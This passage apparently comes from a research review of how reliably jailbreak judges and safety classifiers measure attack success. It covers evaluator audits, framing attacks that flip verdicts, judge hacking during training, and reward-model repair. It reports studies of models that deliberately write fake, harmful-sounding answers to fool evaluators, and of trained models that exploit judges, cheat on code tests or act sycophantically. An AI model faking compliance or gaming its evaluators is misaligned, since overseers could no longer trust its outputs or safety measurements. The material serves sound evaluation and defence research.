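The paper classifies PAIR inconsistently. It describes PAIR as refining prompts with feedback from the target and a safety judge, then lists it among the attacks that don't depend on such feedback. The reason given is that PAIR, by default, queries the target once per prompt and has the response judged afterwards. But if that judgement influences the next prompt, PAIR belongs with the attacks that can exploit an evaluator, which would leave only direct prompting and GCG as a comparison group.

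Most attempts end in a refusal, so labelling every response would have used up the budget on easy cases. The researchers screened the responses with a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, an evaluator that gives a harm score from 0 to 1, and had people label only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves. Paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

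Labellers saw the original request and the response, and rated the response from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A response that seemed to engage but steered away from the request got a 2, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Like HarmBench's criteria, the scale measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct.

The paper gives 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but attaches 78% to the first number and 22% to the second. The percentages look swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also notes that the counts fall as the ratings rise from 1 to 5, which fits a mostly harmless set. (It gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

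On this reading, nearly four in five of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT flagged were false positives, even though the criterion didn't require the answer to work. The set pools attacks and targets in unequal numbers, so this figure doesn't give a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision.

### Accuracy near chance

The researchers then tested Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier as evaluators. They built a set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

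Changing the cutoff did not make the evaluators reliable. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that an evaluator scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 on GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 on GCG.

These figures describe preselected cases, all of which StrongREJECT had flagged. An evaluator that always agreed with StrongREJECT would be right on exactly half of a balanced set of such cases. We would therefore expect accuracy near 50% if the four evaluators tended to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT. This accuracy doesn't mean that they would do no better than chance on an ordinary batch of responses, most of which are plain refusals.

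In the earlier example of 200 candidates for one cell, the evaluator judged about 99% of the responses correctly, yet fewer than a third of those it flagged were harmful. An audit of the flagged responses would reveal how many were false positives, while validation on all the responses would show only that such an evaluator is highly accurate overall.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) reports that the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4% on 596 human-labelled responses from the classifier's own validation set.

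The preselected cases are the important ones for red-teaming, though, because a search keeps the responses its evaluator rates highly. The responses in an archive have therefore also passed an evaluator before anyone measures them. Scoring them with a second evaluator repeats the audit's test, and the audit's result suggests that the second evaluator may add little, even if it did well in validation.

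None of the audits discussed here includes human labels for a MAP-Elites archive, so we don't know how closely an archive resembles this sample. The 100 Rainbow Teaming responses that Samvelyan and colleagues labelled give a much better picture, but about 70% of them were real successes, and a pairwise Judge had selected them.

### Best-of-N after correction

Attack papers usually count a request as broken if the evaluator flags any response to it. In the opening example of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N was the strongest attack by this rule. After the researchers multiplied each attack's attack success rate (ASR) by the evaluator's precision on that attack, Best-of-N became the weakest, because its apparent advantage had come mostly from false positives.

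This rough correction may underestimate Best-of-N's success rate, because multiplying by precision treats each broken request as if it rested on a single flagged response. If 20% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, one flagged response gives a 20% chance of a real success, but ten give an 89% chance of at least one. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because responses to the same request resemble one another, so the chance with ten is probably below 89%. The paper's curves show confidence rising with the number of flagged responses, and the paper recommends collecting several per request instead of stopping at the first.

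The paper also tracked attacks as they were optimised. Human-rated harm, the evaluators' scores and the evaluators' accuracy all stayed roughly flat. The researchers suggest that the optimisation may be fitting noise in the evaluators that has little to do with real harm.

This conclusion goes further than the data allow, because people rated only flagged responses. The flat line shows how harmful the flagged responses were at each stage, not how often the target produced flagged responses. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1% of responses early in an attack and 20% later, and a fifth of the flagged ones are harmful at both stages. The line would be flat, even though the attack had become 20 times as effective. If optimisation increasingly exploited StrongREJECT's errors, the share of flagged responses that were harmful should fall, but the paper reports no clear fall.

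An appendix to the paper offers a more modest reading. Screening with StrongREJECT probably removed most refusals, which would explain why the harm ratings were already fairly high at the start and did not rise. Attacks may work mainly by getting past a refusal, after which more optimisation doesn't make the answer more harmful. If so, a long search can still find new ways past the target's refusals, but a rising score within one successful attack means little.

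### Evaluators that agree and are wrong

If evaluators made unrelated mistakes, a panel of them would be more reliable than any one member. To test this, the researchers defined a concordance score for each response,

S = 1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of evaluators that call the response harmful and H is the entropy, a measure of how divided they are. With four evaluators, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0.

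Evaluators that agreed closely with each other were not reliably accurate. On several requests they were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either. The paper concludes that panels of evaluators are not enough to fix the problem.

*JudgeStressTest*, a set of 971 responses released with the paper, gives a better idea of how much the evaluators' mistakes overlap. For each response, at most one of the four evaluators matched the human label. The researchers drew these responses from a balanced set, apparently the same 2,746 responses, which would make them 35% of the total. If four evaluators with an average accuracy of 53% to 57% made independent mistakes, at most one would be right on only 22% to 27% of the responses.

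When three of the four evaluators were all wrong, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%. If their mistakes were independent, it would have stayed at its usual level, slightly above 50%. Adding a fourth vote from the same kind of classifier would therefore often confirm an error. The preselection probably strengthens this effect, since a harmless response that has already fooled StrongREJECT likely has features that fool other evaluators too.

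The researchers' other remedy, *ReliableBench*, keeps only the 41 of 100 requests that evaluators judged most accurately on average. This raised the evaluators' average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a figure caption.

Some of that gain is probably luck. The researchers appear to have used the same labels to rank the requests and to measure the improvement, and the top items in a noisy ranking tend to look better than they are. The accuracy gain held up on average across attacks and targets, but new labels would be a stronger test. Leaving out 59 requests also narrows the benchmark's coverage. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence, so a developer who tested only on easily judged requests could miss a model's weakness to propaganda requests. Even at 70% accuracy on a balanced set, three in ten verdicts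 would be wrong.

### Scoring an answer in parts

Two of the evaluators in Mu's comparison break their judgement into parts. Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced one of them, StrongREJECT, in 2024 in response to what they called empty jailbreaks, in which a target seems to comply but gives the attacker nothing useful. Earlier evaluators often counted these as successes. In the version Mu tested, a language model follows a rubric. It first decides whether the response is a refusal, which scores 0. It then rates any other response for how specific and how convincing it is, and the program combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

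JADES, which Chu, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the request instead. A model writes sub-questions that a full answer would have to cover and gives each one a weight. It finds the sentences in the response that bear on each sub-question, and scores each partial answer on a five-level scale. The total is

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of sub-question i and sᵢ is its score. With cutoffs at 0.25 and 0.75, JADES can sort responses into failures, partial successes and full successes.

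A user might ask how to collect money for an office cake that will never arrive. JADES might split this request into three weighted questions: what story to tell (0.5), how to collect the money (0.3) and how to explain the missing cake (0.2). The 1890 clerk's speech against swindlers answers none of these, so it scores 0 however often it mentions fraud. A response with only an excellent story scores 0.5, a partial success. A single overall verdict on that response could be success or failure, depending on how heavily the model weighted the story.

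Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, start from the response. Their system cuts it into short pieces and keeps those that bear on the original request. It scores the selection by

quality = relevance − β(1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for padding, and revises the selection until the quality stops improving or a limit on the number of rounds is reached. A final model sees only the request and the selected evidence. This is meant to strip out the role play, code and disclaimers that attacks tend to leave in a response and that can mislead an evaluator.

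### The six-evaluator comparison

Mu tested these three along with the HarmBench classifier and the prompted judges from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, another attack benchmark. All but the HarmBench classifier ran on the same model, an uncensored version of Qwen3.8 27B that would not refuse to read harmful text, so differences between these five come mostly from their methods.

One of the two labelled sets, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four targets and five attacks, including refusals. Three annotators labelled each response as a failure, partial success or success, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The other set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini. Huang and colleagues removed responses with refusal phrases. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, clear and on topic, and 73 responses met this standard.

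JADES had the highest accuracy on both sets, with 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. It wrongly labelled 5.8% of failed attacks as successful on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier came third.

Accuracy can be flattering on JailMeter-Eva, where an evaluator that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. The published rates imply these counts:

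| Evaluator on JailMeter-Eva | Responses flagged | Real successes among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 87% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 81% | 89% |
| JailbreakBench judge | 85 | 55 | 65% | 75% |

All three would give an attack success rate close to the true 22%, but about a third of the successes counted by the JailbreakBench judge were false.

Both this study and the coin-flip audit used the HarmBench classifier, which helps explain how their results fit together. The classifier reached 88.3% accuracy on JailbreakQR, but only 45% and 58% on the responses to direct prompting described above. The classifier was the same, so the difference must come from the responses and the labelling. A likely reason is that neither of Mu's sets consisted only of responses that an evaluator had already flagged. JailMeter-Eva left out obvious refusals but kept failures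 that an evaluator could recognise easily. Real successes made up 22% of both JailMeter-Eva and the full coin-flip set, so a shortage of them can't explain the difference.

Mu's ranking also doesn't show that JADES would do well in the coin-flip audit, which did not test it. The audit used a different version of StrongREJECT too, screening responses with the fine-tuned scorer, while Mu ran the rubric on a much larger model. Running JADES on the 6,642 labelled responses would show whether scoring in parts helps with the hard cases.

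Some evidence suggests that the underlying model matters as much as the method. Huang and colleagues reported 97.27% accuracy for JailMeter on their own dataset, JailMeter-Eva. Mu tested JailMeter and JADES on the same responses, using the same Qwen model for both, and JADES beat JailMeter with 95.2%. JailMeter must therefore have scored lower in Mu's test than in Huang and colleagues' own.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, reversed the order of the top two. They ran both evaluators on Gemini 3 Flash, using the 262 JailbreakQR responses that annotators had not labelled as partial successes:

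| Evaluator on 262 clear cases | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 92.0% | 84.7% | 100.0% |
| JADES | 81.3% | 90.5% | 65.0% |

Leaving out the partial cases should have made the task easier, yet JADES missed more than a third of the real successes. The change of model, or some difference in the set-up, probably hurt its performance. JADES still had the higher precision, so someone worried mainly about false successes could reasonably prefer it. But neither ranking reliably predicts how either evaluator will do on a new model.

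### Off-target and empty answers

Attacks often disguise the request, and the disguise can change which question the target answers. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a request about physical assault that drew a response about assault on the internet. Other evaluators counted this as a success because the text was harmful, even though it didn't answer the request.

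Liu and colleagues sort responses into five categories: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. For the cake fraud, a recipe for sponge cake would be irrelevant. "Think of a good story, collect the money and don't get caught" would be unhelpful, since it stays on topic but gives the fraudster no new information. A plan that could not work would be incorrect.

Their evaluator compares each response with an anchored reference, which describes a full answer using topic keywords and a list of the steps and details needed. A program writes the list by breaking the request into less harmful sub-questions until a language model will answer them, then combining the answers. The evaluator checks for refusal, relevance, detail and correctness in that order, and the first failed check determines the response's category.

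Unlike rubric scoring, the method requires somebody to produce and store a harmful answer key, and any error in the key becomes an error in the evaluator. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the references, so the check for correctness may be weak on specialised topics.

Their human labels are useful even to someone who never uses the evaluator. They ran five attacks on four targets with 200 requests each, which gives 4,000 attempts. Five graduate students assessed the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. Averaging the published rates gives:

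| Evaluator | ASR over all 20 attack-target pairs | ASR for ReNeLLM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| Anchored reference | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Same evaluator without the reference | 18.5% | 28.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% | 30.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 38.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama Guard | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Refusal phrases | 70.0% | 83.9% |

The ReNeLLM attack rewrites a request and places it inside another task. Liu and colleagues found that the rewriting could turn a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft. Llama Guard counted more than four times as many successes for this attack as the human labellers did.

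The errors also changed how the attacks ranked. CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code and encryption, ranked second of the five by GPT-4's scoring, with an average ASR of 38%, and last by human labels, with 6%. Its targets often didn't refuse, but weaker models struggled with the decoding and gave irrelevant or empty answers.

No evaluator had screened these attempts in advance, so the results are a useful check on the coin-flip audit. Even if the HarmBench classifier found every real success, its precision could be no higher than 11.1/35.9, or 31%. Low precision therefore also occurs when responses are not preselected. However, part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues require detailed and accurate guidance, while the HarmBench classifier accepts a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour.

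The anchored-reference evaluator came closest to the human total, and removing the reference nearly doubled its ASR. But the published results compare only totals, so they don't show whether the evaluator flagged the same responses as the labellers. The results table may also contain a copying error, because six of the seven other evaluators have exactly the same ASR for PAIR on Vicuna 7B as on GPT-4o mini, although the human figures differ. Such an error would affect at most two of the 20 pairs.

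### Harmful-sounding but false answers

Liu and colleagues found few failures in the "incorrect" category. Their targets were small or old models, and a more capable model may be better at giving a wrong answer that looks right. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied models that do this deliberately. Instead of refusing a harmful request, such a model writes something that sounds dangerous but is wrong in a way that makes it harmless. In one example, a model gave instructions involving chemicals that don't exist.

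The researchers tested more than 80 models in two ways. In one experiment, they offered each model a choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply, with arguments for each. Many models often chose to pretend, while others, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did. Models from the same family could differ widely, and the researchers found no clear cause. Neither reasoning nor a general tendency to lie made a significant difference.

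In the other experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to write fake answers and removed those that refused. Eight evaluators then scored the fakes, including the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard and StrongREJECT. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every evaluator. StrongREJECT failed even when it ran on GPT-5 mini, because its rubric rewards specific and convincing answers, and a good fake is both. The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to miss harmful responses in general.

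These experiments show that models can fool the evaluators and that some will do so when given the option. They don't measure how often a target fakes its answers in ordinary red-teaming, where nobody suggests it. If a target does, an attack search would favour the prompts that produce the most convincing fakes. The target would then be causing the false successes, and the search's only flaw would be its reliance on the score.

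Whether such a response is a false positive depends on the criterion. Under HarmBench's criteria or the coin-flip labellers' scale, a convincing fake could count as harmful, especially since a labeller without specialist knowledge may not recognise it as fake. If the aim is to estimate how much dangerous information leaks, it is a failed attack.

Panfilov and colleagues had more success with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The probes reliably separated deliberate fakes from honest answers, including on maths problems where a program could check the result. Red-teamers who can see only the target's responses can't use a probe, because it needs the target's activations.

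Wu and colleagues tried to detect false content from the response alone. Their evaluator, SEAV, extracts the steps in an answer, checks each one against web searches, works out which steps depend on others, and checks their order. A final model then scores whether someone could follow the procedure. To test it, they took 154 answers from cases where a model in Panfilov and colleagues' choice experiment had decided to pretend:

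| Evaluator | Fake answers counted as successes |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| Prompted judge | 57.8% |
| Prompted judge with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

The same StrongREJECT set-up had correctly judged 92% of the clear JailbreakQR cases. An evaluator can therefore score highly on ordinary responses and still accept nearly every deliberate fake. Adding web search to the prompted judge, or fact-checking to JADES, made almost no difference. Nobody confirmed that each of the 154 answers was false, so the ideal score may be slightly above zero.

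SEAV still accepted more than two in five of the fakes. Switching the checking model to GLM-5 lowered this to 18.2%, a larger improvement than SEAV had made over the prompted judge. Wu and colleagues also found that vague instructions such as "tighten until secure" could pass, because SEAV mainly checks what an answer contains and can overlook what it leaves out.

SEAV reportedly costs about $200 and takes nine hours to check 1,000 responses one after another. At that rate, checking a finished archive of 100 prompts would cost about $20 and take less than an hour. Using SEAV inside a search that judges thousands of candidates would be far more expensive, and the search could find the fakes that SEAV accepts.

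## Stress tests of evaluators and attempts to retrain them

A stress test changes a response in a way that should not affect the evaluator's verdict and checks whether the verdict changes anyway, whereas an audit measures how often the evaluator is right about existing responses. A stress test needs no target model or search for attacks, so it takes little compute.

### Verdicts that harmless framing reverses

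In the study of 596 HarmBench responses mentioned earlier, Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. Three people labelled each response, and Gao treated their majority verdict as correct. Gao then took the harmful responses that each evaluator had correctly flagged and added harmless framing around them in four ways, leaving the harmful text unchanged. A verdict counted as reversed if the evaluator called any of the four versions safe.

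The published rates imply that about 270 of the 596 responses (45%) were harmful. The ASR and the share of harmless responses flagged can be calculated from the same rates:

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report | Harmless responses flagged | Correct positives reversed by framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 13% | 57.1% |
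| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 1% | 100% |

The same responses would therefore give an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%. The judges' low recall may be partly due to their instructions, which Gao did not tune. The reversal rates for the two Qwen models are based on only 47 and 16 correctly flagged responses, but framing also reversed Phi's verdicts on more than half of the 175 responses it had correctly flagged.

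The HarmBench classifier did much worse when Gao attacked it using its published weights, which let an attacker calculate how each small change to a text would change the score. This attack reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts (70%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 86%), and Gao stopped it after only 50 steps. A search that used the classifier's score but not its weights, and chose from a fixed set of framings, reversed 1 of 15.

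To check that the altered responses were still harmful, two people labelled a random sample of 80 reversed responses. They agreed that 75 were harmful, and a review of the other five found harmful content in all of them. In two of those five, the framing had misled one of the annotators in the same way as it had misled the judges.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in commonly used safety judges. Changing the style of responses in a dataset raised the false-negative rate by up to 24 percentage points, and deliberate attacks made some judges classify every harmful response as safe. They warn that a low ASR from such a judge could create a false sense of security.

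### Missed harm and inflated success

Both studies try to make the evaluator classify harmful responses as safe, which produces false negatives, whereas a red-team search is rewarded for false positives. Misleading framing in a target's response would therefore lower the attack success rate.

The results show that evaluators respond to surface features, and an evaluator misled by them in one direction may well be misled in the other. But how often framing reverses an evaluator's verdicts is a poor guide to how often it wrongly flags harmless responses. In Gao's data, the two rates rank the evaluators in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier, whose verdicts were rarely reversed, wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless responses, while the two Qwen judges, whose verdicts were reversed most easily, wrongly flagged about 1%. Choosing a search evaluator for its low reversal rate would therefore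 have meant choosing the one with the most false positives. This may be because framing is less likely to change a verdict to "safe" when the evaluator readily labels responses "harmful". However, the Qwen figures come from only two or three false positives each, so the pattern needs a larger test.

These tests also give the attacker more control than a red-team search does. The experimenter edited the response, whereas a red-teamer writes only the prompt and depends on the target model to produce a response that the evaluator will misjudge.

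A stress test for harmless responses misjudged as harmful would start with harmless responses that the evaluator gets right. One could take the 1890 clerk's speech against swindlers, add more indignant talk about fraud without adding any usable advice, and count how often the verdict changed to "harmful". This would measure only the effect of changes prepared in advance. Measuring how far a search inflates its results requires running a search against the evaluator and checking what it finds.

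### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

School mathematics makes such a check easy because a program can tell whether the final answer is right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to write solutions to word problems. The reward came from a judge model that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A wrong solution that the judge accepts is a false positive, like a harmless response that a red-teaming judge counts as a successful attack.

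Wang tested 12 pairings of a model and a judge. The judge came to accept more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points on average. These are some results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, before training and after 150 steps. The last column uses a cutoff at which each judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, and its second figure averages steps 101 to 150.

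| Judge | Correct answers to new problems | New answers the judge accepts | Wrong training answers above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, at most 27% of the accepted answers were correct by the end (25 out of 91), assuming the judge accepted every correct answer. Most of the wrong answers it accepted were fluent solutions with a wrong set-or an arithmetic error. For example, one solution added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41.

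The earlier calculation with 200 candidates per cell assumed that the evaluator's false-positive rate stays at 1%. In Wang's experiment, even the best judge's false-positive rate roughly tripled. If training against a safety evaluator also tripled its false-positive rate without changing its recall, the share of flagged attacks that were real would fall from 31% to about 13%.

Wang also rewarded the models for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judge had kept it from improving. The smaller model showed no detectable gain under either reward, so it may simply have needed longer training.

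The main question of the study was what determines how quickly and how far a judge can be exploited. One theory is that it depends on how much more capable the judge is than the model it scores. Another is that it depends on the judge alone. Wang measured exploitation by

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and FPR is the rate at a later step. If h is 0, nothing has changed, and if h is 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer.

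Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up with a lower h (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within a family, the larger judge also did better. But size predicted h poorly across families: h reached 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2 7B. The evidence on speed is weaker. In both comparisons Wang specified in advance, the pairing with the larger gap between judge and model reached an h of 0.5 sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. This contradicts the first theory, but 12 pairings are too few to distinguish the two theories statistically.

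A second judge would have exposed much of the inflation. Wang gave Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that had exploited the Qwen judges. For answers that had exploited the weakest Qwen judge, h was 0.05 for one model and −0.18 for the other, so they were hardly more convincing to the Llama judge than ordinary mistakes in the first case and less convincing in the second. For answers that had exploited the two stronger judges, h was between 0.07 and 0.36. A held-out evaluator from another model family might therefore be useful in red-teaming too, although the coin-flip audit found that safety classifiers share many of their errors.

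The models in this experiment wrote the text that the judge scored, which again gives them more control than an attacker who only writes prompts. The judges also answered with a single word and no reasoning. The rates therefore may not carry over to red-teaming, but the experiment shows that a search can turn a moderate false-positive rate into a very high one within 150 steps. Wang ran a new search against each judge but did not try to repair any of them.

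### Retraining a reward model on its own failures

The easiest way to repair a prompted judge is to rewrite its instructions, for example by adding a stricter definition of harm, but a red-teamer can't assume that the judge will apply the new definition. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and specialised safety judges and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had learned in training.

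*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that searches for poor responses a reward model scores highly and then trains the model to score them lower. The method targets scores that are too high, but these scores measure quality rather than harm.

The method uses two reward models. R₁ is the one to be repaired, and R₂ provides a second opinion. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model to write responses y to a prompt x, with the reward

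R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

T(x) is the average score of an ordinary response to that prompt, λ is a weight of about 10, and C is a penalty large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The attacker's reward is therefore highest for a response that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates very low. A filter then keeps only the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

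Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models in this way. Human annotators labelled 50 pairs for each attack method and confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

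A Llama model with 405 billion parameters, acting as judge, confirmed only 24% of the second model's failures, while the annotators confirmed 83%. Even a very large judge can therefore miss most of another evaluator's errors.

To repair the reward model, the program pairs the bad response from each attack with an ordinary one and marks the ordinary one as better. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and trains a new reward model from scratch. Then it trains a new attacker against the new model and repeats the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

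So the repaired model faced a new search, not just the failures already found. But every search used the same method, which can only find errors on which R₁ and R₂ disagree, so a mistake common to both would survive every round. Bukharin and colleagues also used the repaired models to train language models in the normal way, which is a different kind of search. Quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

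The repair had little effect on ordinary accuracy. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the overall score rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The score for ordinary chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%, and the safety score fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Computing time tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse.

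In principle, a red-teamer could use the same method to repair a search evaluator, by looking for responses that it rates harmful and a second evaluator rates safe. But people would have to check the labels. Adv-RM could skip human labelling because strong disagreement usually meant that the response was bad. When Bukharin and colleagues compared disagreement with true quality, the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's responses and only −0.05 for ordinary ones. With two safety classifiers, strong disagreement could just as well mean that the second had missed real harm. If the program labelled such a response harmless and trained on it, the repaired evaluator would learn to miss that harm too.

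### Repairing joint failures

*ARES* searches for the joint failures described earlier. For each attack, a language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, then writes one harmful and one safe response to it. The reward model scores both responses, so the attack tests the reward model even when the target refuses. The target then responds to the prompt, and a separate judge grades that response from 0 to 5.

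The search favours whatever has worked before. After a success, the program increases the weight w of each ingredient in the prompt, so that it will choose that ingredient more often:

new w = min( w · [1 + 0.2 · (judge's score / 5) + 0.2 · min(reward / 40, 1)], 0.15 )

Weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. A response multiplies the weight by 1.4, up to the cap, if it gets 5 from the judge and at least 40 from the reward model, and by 1.2 if it gets 5 from the judge and 0 from the reward model. This steers the search towards joint failures, as intended.

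It also makes some of the judge's errors valuable. Suppose the target refuses politely, the reward model correctly gives the refusal a 40, and the judge wrongly gives it a 3 for harm. The multiplier is then 1.32, which is higher than for a truly harmful response that the reward model correctly gave a 0.

A human check suggests that this was uncommon. Liang and colleagues had three security researchers label 100 random responses from the search. The researchers agreed with the judge on all the responses it had scored 0 and on 96% of those it had scored higher. This is unusually good evidence because the search had used the judge's scores. However, any score above 0 counted as unsafe, including scores for vague partial engagement with the request, so the 96% doesn't mean that nearly all the flagged responses could do real harm.

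Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, training it on pairs that mark the safe response as better than the harmful one. To keep it from becoming overcautious, they mix in general helpfulness examples and harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

After retraining the target too, the researchers ran the whole search again with the same method and judge. The share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This rate covers the target and the reward model together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repairing the reward model. A target that refuses more often would lower the rate by itself.

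The reward model was also tested alone, on RewardBench:

| Part of RewardBench | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial requests it should want refused | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| All safety tests | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| Harmless requests it should want answered | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| Difficult chat | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning | 98.3% | 98.2% |

The main drawback was slightly more caution towards harmless requests. The retrained target also became more cautious, wrongly refusing 10% of harmless requests on another test, up from 7% before the safety training. When Liang and colleagues left the examples of harmless requests out of the training, it wrongly refused 19%.

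*ARES* does not repair the judge that ran the search. The repair it does make reduces missed harm, but any false successes from the judge go into the training data as examples of harm.

### A hacker against an auditor

Retraining can correct only errors that somebody has found. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise undeserved high scores. The auditor receives the reward model's internal activations rather than the text, and estimates the probability, A, that a response is genuinely good.

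In the first stage, a language model called the hacker tries to get high scores without being caught. It maximises the average of

R + λ log A − β · KL

where R is the reward model's score and KL is a penalty for drifting too far from normal language. Log A is close to 0 when the auditor considers a response genuine and strongly negative when it does not, so an exploit that the auditor recognises earns the hacker little.

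The auditor trains on the preferred responses in the original human data as examples of genuine quality, and on selected responses from the hacker as examples of exploitation. Some of the hacker's responses may be good, so the program needs a way to choose. It scores each one by

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how much more reward the response earns than the one people preferred. C measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the response differs from a rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. A high S therefore means the response earned an unusually high reward in an unusual way. The hacker and the auditor take turns improving, and the program keeps old exploits that the auditor still misses for further training.

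In the second stage, the auditor is frozen and a new language model trains normally, but with the reward

R · A^γ

where γ, usually 2, sets how severe the gate is. In one test, the auditor gave an average A of 0.89 to genuine responses and 0.21 to exploits. Squaring these leaves about 79% of the reward for a typical genuine response and 4% for a typical exploit. (This works only when R is positive, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number raises it.) The reward model's own scores for the two groups were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89.

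Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding answers to make them longer, and cheating on programming tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two of them:

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code that passes new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
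| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The third and fourth rows come from the same hacker data, so the difference between them is evidence that the gate helped more than retraining did. The auditor barely reduced helpfulness, but it misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses, depending on the task and the type of error.

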